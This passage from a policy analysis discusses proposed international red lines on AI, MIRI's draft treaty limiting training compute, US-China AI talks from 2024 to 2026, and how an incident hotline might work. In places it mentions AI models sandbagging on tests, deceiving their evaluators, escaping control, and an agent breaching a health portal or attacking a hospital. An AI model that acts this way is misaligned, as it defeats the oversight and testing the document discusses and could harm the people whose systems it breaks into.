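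IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) left much drafting to be done. Its red line on cyberattacks would rule out any system able to carry out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm", but it gives no figure for "serious". Its red line on power forbids AI systems to "unduly" increase their influence. An agent that rents an extra server to finish a job gains a little power, and the statement doesn't make clear whether that counts as undue.

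The line on deception covers only systems that can consistently mislead their designers or regulators about whether they might cross the other four lines. Any list that relies on testing needs a rule like this, because test results can't be trusted if a model can reliably fool its testers.

The scientists returned to the problem of testing in Venice in September 2024. Gardels prints their recommendations in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. They include "early-warning thresholds", levels of ability that suggest a model is getting close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. If a model is above them, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a reasoned argument with evidence that the system is unlikely to cause harm, and governments could require independent experts to approve it before any further training or release. Developers would therefore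 have to stop and check before they reached the red line.

Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu, took part in these meetings, so the wording is acceptable to at least some prominent people in China. *Special Edition*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, reports that scientists from both sides called for red lines again in Shanghai in July 2025. But unlike scientists signing a statement, governments would have to give up an advantage.

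### The Global Call and its deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* tried to turn such statements into an agreement between governments. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025. The call urged governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Z.ai, the Chinese company that develops the GLM models, has also signed.

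The campaign does not endorse a particular list, but it gives ten examples. Six restrict what people may do with AI, such as give it control of nuclear launches, impersonate humans or run mass surveillance. The other four restrict AI systems themselves. One would forbid any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it.

A ban on mass surveillance would be the hardest of these limits to include in an agreement with China. The campaign notes that all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's educational and cultural organisation, adopted a recommendation in 2021 against using AI for mass surveillance. China adopted it too, and its security agencies still use AI to watch the people of Xinjiang. The recommendation is not binding and nobody inspects compliance, so its universal support is weak evidence of what governments would accept in an enforceable treaty.

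The campaign called for an agreement to be in operation by the end of 2026, but under its own timetable governments would only have been starting to negotiate by then, even if every step had succeeded. The campaign hoped that states would endorse some initial lines at a summit in India in February 2026 and define them further at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By the end of the year, a General Assembly resolution or a statement by willing ministers would invite negotiations on a treaty.

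The organisers held six workshops in five countries within six months, involving diplomats from more than twenty countries. They report that the same six subjects came up each time: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattack, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. However, people who attend a workshop on red lines probably favour them already. Agreeing on a subject is also much easier than agreeing on a limit.

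Governments had other priorities at the July dialogue. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in the preceding consultations, governments were the only group to rank help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common limits and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reports that in late November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries for a global framework on AI risks within a year. The call had wanted governments to finish that work by December, and with about a month left they seemed certain to miss the deadline.

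### A compact on extreme risks

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes building on what governments already do. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) describes the group's finding that the United States, China, India, the United Arab Emirates and others increasingly manage the worst AI risks in complementary ways. The group's proposed Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks would leave national laws in place and add shared definitions, minimum safeguards and a common response to emergencies.

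At the launch in Geneva in July 2026, the group's president, Sundeep Waslekar, suggested that countries could treat a model as high-risk if its training used more than 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, develop common standards for testing models before release, and keep a register of dangerous incidents, according to ICT4Peace. Thomas Greminger, who directs the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, supports the compact in GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). He thinks a shared sense of threat may be enough to bring rivals together, and cites the UN cybercrime convention as evidence that states can still cooperate. That convention is also a warning, because its very broad definition of "serious crime" extended it far beyond the harms its supporters usually mention.

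Governments would give up little under the compact, because crossing its threshold triggers scrutiny rather than a ban. But the suggested range for the threshold is so wide that a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be high-risk at one end and exempt at the other. The threshold might also miss leading Chinese models. DeepSeek-V3, near the state of the art in 2025, used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a thirtieth of the lowest figure in the range. If Chinese companies keep getting strong results from less compute, American companies would face most of the scrutiny.

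### Limits on capability, use and conduct

These lists mix three kinds of limit. Limits on capability cover what an AI system can do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen. Limits on use cover what people do with a system, such as letting it launch a missile. Limits on conduct cover how developers build and run AI, including how much compute they use and whether they test a model before release.

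Limits on capability address the danger most directly. If no model can design a pathogen, a terrorist who steals a model cannot use it to design one, and an agent that escapes cannot design one either. But Scher and his co-authors at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, point out that nobody can reliably predict before training what a new model will be able to do. Developers may therefore break the limit by accident and find out only after the dangerous model exists. Some models also do worse on tests than they could, which researchers call sandbagging.

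Someone must also write the tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants scientists in China, America and elsewhere to jointly work out what evidence a developer should provide and how others could check it without seeing model weights or trade secrets. But Dong thinks it naive to expect verification to remove politics, because people still have to decide where the red lines go and which test data to use.

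Limits on use leave the technology alone, so governments give up less and accept them more readily. The 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, for example, forbids armies to use lasers designed to blind people permanently but leaves them free to develop lasers for other purposes. Such limits work when the danger comes from a person's decision, but they do little against loss of control, because an AI system that escapes can do harm without anyone deciding to misuse it. Other governments may also learn of a breach only after the weapon has been used.

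Violations of limits on conduct are easier to count, and an inspector can find them before anyone is hurt. But these limits address harm only indirectly. A compute threshold might stop a harmless weather model and allow a small model trained on data about viruses.

Negotiators can combine the three. Developers who planned to exceed a certain amount of compute would have to give notice and test the model. If the tests showed it had crossed an early-warning threshold, they would have to make a safety case before going further. A short list of forbidden uses would cover dangers that depend on human decisions, such as nuclear launch. The compute figure would only determine which models are tested, so a mistake in setting it would matter less than it would in a ban.

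### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed published proposal relies mainly on limits on conduct, which it uses as bans. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) provide a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They belong to MIRI's Technical Governance Team and believe that superintelligence, in the researchers' sense, could kill everyone if companies build it with present methods. Their treaty would postpone superintelligence until it was safe, possibly for decades.

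The draft treaty defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who trains AI beyond the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Checking compliance then involves calculating whether the training exceeded those limits, rather than assessing what the AI can do.

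| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from exceptions for work such as medical technology or self-driving cars |
| Further training of a model that predates the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |

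These limits are very low. By the rule of thumb given earlier, a model with 100 billion weights would reach 10²⁴ FLOP after about 1.7 trillion tokens. The example model in that passage, with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, would use twelve times the limit. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models that had exceeded it by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not improve them much. The compact's threshold is at least 100 times as high, and crossing it would only lead to more scrutiny.

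A limit on chips supports the limit on training. The draft would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s to keep the chips in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Each can perform about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the shortest time in which 16 could finish a training run is

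time = training compute ÷ (16 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ per second).

A run of 10²² FLOP would take about a week, and one of 10²⁴ FLOP about two years. Chips rarely work at full speed, so both would take longer. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could do modest training but would need years to reach the forbidden level. To stop people from linking several small clusters into a large one, the draft counts chips together if they share a location, a fast connection or a workload, though inspectors would still need a way to find them.

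Scher and colleagues would also restrict research, because better methods let developers reach the same ability with less compute each year, and a fixed compute limit would gradually lose its effect. Their draft treaty forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and would check on them through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

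This part would be especially hard to apply fairly between a democracy and an authoritarian state. An American researcher who learned of a secret project could tell a journalist or a member of Congress, but a Chinese researcher who spoke out might go to prison even if the treaty promised protection. The United States would therefore learn less about Chinese research than China learned about American research, and would have reason to doubt a report that found no violations.

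The draft's numerical limits have precedents. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. This left no room to argue about whether a bomb was "large", but they still had to measure the explosions. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, other experts disputed their seismic estimates, and the treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two countries had agreed on better measurements. Countries would similarly need to agree on how to count FLOP. The draft counts fine-tuning as training, for example, and specifies how to treat operations on less precise numbers.

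Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. They also accept that governments could abuse the power to watch data centres and researchers. They answer that the race is more dangerous for liberty, because whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, might hold power that nobody could challenge. That answer is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close, because otherwise people would live with the surveillance for decades and get little protection in return.

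They do not expect the treaty soon, because neither government is worried enough. They propose starting with confidence-building and transparency measures and working up to the full text as political support grows. Waiting is risky, however, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments would have to monitor how people run AI as well as how they train it, which would be far more intrusive.

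Scher and colleagues think that even a 10% chance of human extinction should persuade leaders to agree. In the racing game described earlier, 10% was not enough, since racing alone was worth 90 and mutual restraint only 60. But that game gave a catastrophe a value of 0. If its value is −*C* instead, racing alone is worth

(0.9 × 100) − (0.1 × *C*) = 90 − 0.1*C*,

which is less than 60 when *C* is more than 300. A leader would then hold back, if he trusted his rival to do the same, as long as he thought extinction more than three times as bad as sole leadership was good. Most people surely think it is much worse than that. The main obstacle is therefore to convince leaders that the 10% is real, since those who think the danger is a hoax will see only the costs.

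### Rewriting a military pledge

Limits that require states to give up less also need careful drafting. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent described an understanding that humans would remain involved in major military actions. If the two governments wrote this down as "no major military operation without a human being involved", almost every word would be open to dispute.

"Major" might refer to the number of troops, the number of deaths or the political consequences. A single missile fired at an aircraft carrier is a small action that could start a war, while each of a thousand drone strikes might count as minor.

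"Operation" could mean one attack or a whole campaign. If a general approves a campaign and machines then choose ten thousand targets, a human was involved in the operation but not in any of the strikes. It is also unclear whether "operation" includes a cyberattack on a power station or the jamming of a satellite, and so whether the pledge covers them.

"Involved" is the weakest word in the pledge because it could describe a human who chooses each target, approves a machine's choice, watches with the power to stop it, or only switches the system on. It arguably even covers an engineer who wrote the software. The pledge also doesn't require the human involved to have any authority, or enough time and information to make a real decision.

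A tighter clause might read:

> Neither party shall attack the other's forces, territory or satellites, by physical or digital means, without approval from a commander whom its government has named in advance. The commander must know the targets, the weapons and the expected damage. Each approval shall list its targets and expire after 12 hours. This rule does not apply to automatic defence against incoming missiles and uncrewed aircraft. Each party shall record every approval and show the relevant record to a joint commission within 72 hours of an incident.

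This clause replaces "major" with a statement of who the victim is, because the danger both governments share is a war between them. It replaces "operation" with a list of targets and a time limit, and "involved" with approval by a named person who has specified information. The exception is necessary because missiles can arrive too quickly for anyone to approve each interception.

The United States would lose some of the value of drones that keep fighting after jamming cuts them off from their operators. American planners want large numbers of these drones to help defend Taiwan, where a list of targets could soon be out of date because ships would move. The United States would also have to show China records that revealed how its commanders make decisions and how quickly.

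China would face the same limit on its own drones and on mass missile attacks against American ships. It would also have to tell Washington which officers could order an attack. Xi might particularly dislike this, since he has purged many generals and may not want to give the rest that authority, or let foreigners know that he has withheld it.

Both governments would also lose an excuse. If a Chinese drone sank an American ship, Beijing could no longer just call it a malfunction. It would have to either produce an approval, which would prove that the attack was deliberate, or admit that nobody had given one.

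The records could be false. Each side could send the other a daily digital fingerprint of its log, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents. If anyone later altered an entry, the log would no longer match the code. This would not stop an officer from entering a false approval at the time, and neither side could see during a battle whether the other was obeying the rule. The clause would be most useful after a first, isolated incident, when both governments wanted to know whether it was an accident before deciding how to respond.

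It would also leave the United States and China free to use autonomous weapons against anyone else. The states that wanted a treaty in Geneva would find that inadequate, but a broader rule would require both countries to give up weapons they expect to use in other wars.

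## Negotiating between Washington and Beijing

Some negotiators would have the United States and China agree on the main limits on AI before inviting other states. A limit that both governments kept would cover most of the leading models. Two governments can also bargain directly, whereas in a large conference any state may hold out for a concession. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took shape this way. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, and the other members then won changes, including a promise to pursue nuclear disarmament.

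Two-party talks leave out other countries that an accident could hurt. An OpenAI agent breached a health portal in Australia, which would have no part in a channel between Washington and Beijing. Two-party talks also leave out the Netherlands and Taiwan, whose companies make the most advanced chipmaking machines and chips. When the two governments quarrel, no other country can keep the arrangement going. In August 2022 Beijing suspended a hotline with Washington after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have used it little, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

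### The Moscow–Washington hotline

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the planned AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone." The original 1963 hotline did not use a telephone, but it is a useful model because its history shows what such a line can and cannot do.

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had no quick way to reach each other. Embassy staff had to translate, encode and cable their letters, which took hours. The Soviet ambassador in Washington gave his telegrams to a Western Union messenger who came by bicycle. At the end of the crisis, Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio because it would reach Kennedy sooner that way.

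The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in June 1963 to set up a direct communications link, which opened on 30 August. A cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki connected teleprinters in Washington and Moscow, with a radio circuit as a backup. Staff tested the line every hour. The leaders wrote in their own languages, and written text gave translators time to get the meaning right. Operators encrypted each message with a single-use tape of random characters, so neither country had to show the other its cipher machines.

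The memorandum required each government to keep its end of the link working and to deliver messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send any. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, the leaders exchanged about twenty messages. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, Lyndon Johnson used the link to explain that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting.

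The hotline did not limit weapons, and the Soviet stockpile of nuclear warheads grew roughly tenfold between 1963 and 1986. The two countries had no duty to report accidents until 1971, eight years after the hotline agreement. A separate agreement then required each to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war.

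### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, which Joe Biden and Xi had agreed to near San Francisco the previous November. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) gives the Chinese account. The head of the foreign ministry's North American department led the Chinese side, with officials from the science, planning, industry and internet agencies. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American side. Each delegation explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them at home. China asked for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry, while the Americans raised China's misuse of AI.

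The governments issued separate accounts of the meeting, and neither announced any new commitment. The delegations never met for a second round.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. The White House wrote that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, China's official summary made the same point about nuclear weapons. Because both governments put it in writing, this is the best-documented American and Chinese commitment on the use of AI. But they only affirmed a need, and neither promised to change a system, report on one or let anyone verify compliance.

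The Geneva talks apparently did not cover nuclear decisions, so the Lima statement is not evidence that meetings between officials lead to agreements. The statement may have depended more on a president who wanted a result before he left office.

### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Beijing in May 2026. During the visit Bessent told CNBC that the two governments would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep advanced models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists. A few days later the Chinese spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed that the presidents had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments. He does not mention a protocol in the remarks quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report. In late September Bessent still described protocols as something future talks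 could address, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He now also raised AI agents that nobody could control.

Each side was suspicious of the other. The White House had recently accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale". According to Asia Times (2026), some Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted talks because it feared it was losing the race, after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Less formal contacts continued. In August, about 40 officials, scholars and businesspeople discussed AI and other subjects in Beijing at a Track 1.5 dialogue, which mixes officials with private experts, according to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026).

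Shortly before Xi's state visit in September, Bessent met his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng. *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the United States had proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the proposal covered AI incidents that threatened national security. On the day of the summit, Trump ruled out anything more ambitious, writing that AI would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that his guardrail was the Department of Justice.

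The governments again published separate accounts. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese statement.

| Subject | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
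| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel | The same |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication | Not mentioned | To be concluded "as soon as possible" |

The commitments on AI are almost identical. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, China's foreign ministry later said that it "respects the US side's wording" on super intelligence, a response that avoids adopting the term.

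The two governments disagreed more seriously about where the talks should lead. Speaking for China, Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the United Nations at the centre of a fairer system of governance. But Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

Neither account includes a commitment by either government to limit, test or delay any AI system. Stan points out that the White House did not define "incident", and Berkowitz notes that nobody had explained what each side would tell the other.

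The agreement on AI was also part of a much larger package that included tariff cuts, coal sales and a loan of two pandas to Atlanta's zoo. Bessent handles trade with China as well as AI, so the talks have a powerful sponsor, but a trade dispute could easily interrupt them. The trade truce between the two countries was due to expire on 10 November, and they had extended it by only two months.

### The November meetings

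Officers and defence officials from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis. The Chinese defence ministry counted this as the working group's fourth meeting, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*. The group had already met in October 2020, as South China Morning Post's *Days before American poll, China and US militaries talk crisis prevention* reported at the time. UA.News and Diário de Notícias' *China e EUA acordam reforçar comunicação militar para reduzir riscos de conflito* mistakenly call the November meeting the first.

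Cynthia Karras, the Pentagon official responsible for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They discussed extra channels and faster ways to exchange information, but the Pentagon gave no details of any agreement. Neither government's published account mentioned AI. The talks still matter because if a drone under AI control hit a ship, the two militaries would have to respond before any AI specialists did. The militaries also met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to review their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026).

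In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest American description of the AI dialogue's purpose, saying it should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and to set up a direct channel for serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China. Exchanging testing methods is a sensible start, since Bucknall and colleagues rated shared protocols among the safer kinds of cooperation. But companies in both countries could ignore the methods their governments exchange.

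Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", which he presented as one of the trip's main achievements. In the same interview, according to The Straits Times, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he alleged had taken part in cyberattacks. He thought the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition".

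Xinhua reported a proposal by Xi, whereas Bessent reported an agreement between both presidents. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* and Rediff (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xi's quoted words applied to AI in general and did not mention the armed forces. The joint decision that Global Times reported from the meeting was to draw up an action plan for "a constructive relationship of strategic stability".

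Both accounts could be accurate. The presidents may have agreed on military AI in conversation, and Chinese officials may have preferred not to publicise it. But nobody can hold China to a promise it has not announced. The evidence for the 2026 Shenzhen agreement is one American official's description on television, whereas both governments put the 2024 Lima statement in writing. This and the pledge's loose wording make the Shenzhen agreement weaker than the Lima statement, even though it would cover many more weapons.

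It is unclear whether the AI dialogue itself met in November. VOA had expected a round of talks during or around the Shenzhen summit. On the day of the presidents' meeting, Veja reported that officials would settle the details of the incident channel in the coming days. Later reports on the summit's results by The Straits Times and VOA describe no separate session of the dialogue, name no delegates and give no date for opening the channel.

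The two governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange. The Korea Times had read the September fact sheet that way. If so, they met their deadline without bringing together the specialists who would have to design the channel. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### How an incident channel would work

The 1963 hotline connected two leaders who controlled the weapons they wrote about. An AI channel is harder to design, because a president may know nothing about an agent that a private company has released. Suppose a California company's agent breaks into a Wuhan hospital's computers and starts shutting them down. The two governments would have to find out what was happening, decide it was serious enough to discuss, reach the right people and exchange useful information without giving away too much.

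The American government would first need to hear from the company. Triolo has pointed out that this requires reporting rules within each country, and the existing rules do not fit the purpose well. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury, and the report goes to the state. New York's limit of about 72 hours would also be too slow for the hospital. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 set a one-hour deadline for some serious cybersecurity incidents, but they mostly cover damage to an operator's own networks rather than damage its AI does to someone else's.

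A faster deadline would not help if the company, like OpenAI in July, did not know what its agent was doing. The hospital in Wuhan might notice the intrusion first, so the channel should carry questions as well as warnings. Beijing could then ask whether an intrusion came from an American laboratory, and Washington would need legal power to demand an answer from its companies within hours.

The governments also have to agree on which incidents require notice. Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan, of the Brookings Institution, expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. In the Wuhan case, Triolo's threshold would require notice as soon as the agent got in,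 while Chan's would require it only when the systems began to fail. Under the American proposal of September, officials could withhold notice by arguing that one hospital was not a matter of national security.

A low threshold gives earlier warning but could produce so many notices that officials stop reading them carefully. One solution is for technical staff to tell each other about any cross-border break-in and call in senior officials only when lives or essential services are at risk. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks an incident that affected nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. She distinguishes accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. A government is unlikely to give notice of its own attack, but it might warn a rival about one by criminals.

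Aalok Mehta, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told the Los Angeles Times that the value of a hotline would depend on "who will be staffing it" and how much each government prioritised it. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff, either in the existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The institutes have the right expertise, but neither the American one nor its Chinese counterpart can order a company to shut down an agent, so they would need a direct line to an official who can.

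China has left American calls unanswered before. In April 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft, the American ambassador could not reach senior Chinese officials for many hours. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. American specialists often attribute such silences to Chinese officials' reluctance to speak before the leadership has decided on a position. A channel could allow for this by requiring technical staff to acknowledge every message within an hour, without having to explain or admit anything. Regular drills would test whether staff met that deadline.

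What a notice contains determines whether anyone believes it. Suppose that Beijing at first thinks the attack on the hospital is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental. It also thinks that Washington would give notice of 80% of accidents within six hours, and would falsely describe 20% of deliberate attacks as accidents. If a notice arrives, the probability of an accident is

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

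If no notice arrives, the same calculation gives a 20% chance of an accident, compared with the 50% Beijing would assume without a channel. The missing notice therefore makes Beijing more suspicious, which is dangerous if there was an accident and the company had not noticed it. If Beijing thought Washington would lie about 80% of its attacks, a notice would leave the probability at 50%.

A useful notice should therefore include information that a deliberate attacker would not want to give away, ideally details that help the victim stop the attack, such as the addresses the agent is using or the passwords it has stolen. The hospital could test these details immediately, but not an assurance that nobody had ordered the attack. Washington should also say whether the agent is still running and when it will send more information.

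Such details may expose secrets, because a notice reveals to a rival something about what the model can do and how it escaped. If the agent used a software flaw that nobody else knew about, a full description would let China's hackers use it too. Beijing would have worries too, because confirming which computers the agent had reached would reveal weak points in Chinese networks. Triolo told VOA that the channel could remain useful at times of tension, but that whether it lasted would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

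They could release information in stages. The first message would contain only what the hospital needed to limit the damage, and a fuller account would follow once companies had repaired the flaw. The American company could also send digital fingerprints of the agent's files, so that the hospital could search its computers for matches without learning how the files worked. This would fail if the agent had rewritten its own code. The 1963 hotline used single-use tapes for a similar reason: they let Washington and Moscow encrypt messages without revealing their more sensitive encryption methods to each other.

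A laboratory that expects its reports to reach Beijing may tell Washington less, which would damage the domestic reporting that the channel depends on. To protect the company, the law could require officials to leave its name out of notices sent abroad and pass on only what the victim needs.

### What specialists expect

Most specialists who have commented on the dialogue expect little from it. Those who spoke to VOA before the Shenzhen summit did not think the two governments would discuss technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought a realistic goal was to discuss how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Exchanging information about recent incidents and safety practices would have been enough to make the November round a success, but neither government is known to have reported such an exchange.

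Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University, expected the agenda to be broader than in 2024 and to include subjects such as AI's effect on youth employment. In the AFP report published by TAG24, he suggested discussing American chip exports in separate meetings to improve the atmosphere. That might stop the complaints that took up part of the Geneva talks, but it would also remove from the AI talks the concession that China most wants in return for accepting limits on its own AI.

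Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September summit may have achieved nearly as much as U.S.-China relations allow. China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thinks talks could help both governments understand the risks.

The record since 2024 fits his view, but part of the obstacle is Trump's opposition to limits, which he or a later president could drop.

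What rivals will accept can also change quickly. In August 1963, the month the hotline opened, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been negotiating over tests for nearly five years. But Kennedy and Khrushchev had come close to nuclear war the previous October, and nothing AI has done so far has frightened Trump and Xi as badly.

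## Bringing in the other states

Any limit that the United States and China agreed on would bind only two of the 193 members of the United Nations. Other states could join in four ways: by negotiating a universal treaty through the UN, signing a declaration at a summit, joining a small group that admits more members over time, or passing similar laws at home.

| Route | Who can block it | Usual speed | What it has produced on AI |
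|---|---|---|---|
| Universal treaty through the UN | Any member, where the forum works by consensus; elsewhere nobody alone, but a state can refuse to join | Several years, sometimes more than ten | No treaty so far; resolutions, a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue |
| Summit declaration | Usually nobody, since a state that objects can decline to sign | Months | Statements without legal force |
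| Club | The founders, who choose the terms and the members | A year or two | A network of government testing institutes; a Chinese-led organisation |
| Parallel national rules | Each country's own government, legislature and courts | Months to years | The EU's AI Act, Chinese rules on chatbots, American state laws |

Parallel rules can be the fastest option, because they need no agreed text. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from abroad, and Mikhail Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later. But neither country could inspect the other's cuts, and outsiders still do not know how fully Russia carried them out. National AI laws have the same weakness. A government can also repeal its own law without breaking a promise to anyone, and the law may not reach a company that moves its work abroad.

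None of the four routes has yet produced a way to enforce limits on AI. The Future of Life Institute found no international initiative that dealt with either compliance or emergency response.

### Summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It invited China over the objections of some British politicians, including the former prime minister Liz Truss. China was one of the 28 countries that signed the summit's general declaration. The next day a smaller group of governments, without China, made a more practical agreement with leading companies on testing models before release. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI safety under Yoshua Bengio, and about 30 governments, including China's, nominated experts to advise him.

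At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, China's government did not sign the ministers' statement. But the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, joined G42 and 14 other companies in an unenforced promise to set risk thresholds for their models and to stop work if they could not stay below them.

At the Paris summit in February 2025, about 60 countries and organisations, including China, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and Britain refused. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation and against partnerships with authoritarian governments, while Britain complained that the text was vague about global governance and did not adequately address national security.

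At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, 86 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration that was mainly about spreading the benefits of AI. The White House's Michael Kratsios told the summit that his government would "totally reject" global governance of AI, and he evidently saw no conflict between that position and the declaration.

The number of countries signing roughly tripled in just over two years, while the main subject changed from catastrophic harm to access and growth. This change came partly because France and India, as hosts, wanted investment. But governments also sign a declaration more readily when it requires less of them, so the longer list of signatories in New Delhi does not mean that more governments now accept limits on dangerous AI.

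### The United Nations

The General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. In March, the United States proposed the first, a call for safe and trustworthy AI that more than 120 states co-sponsored. In July, China proposed the second, on helping poorer countries build AI skills and infrastructure, and more than 140 states co-sponsored it. Each country supported the other's resolution. Both resolutions left out military AI, and neither is binding.

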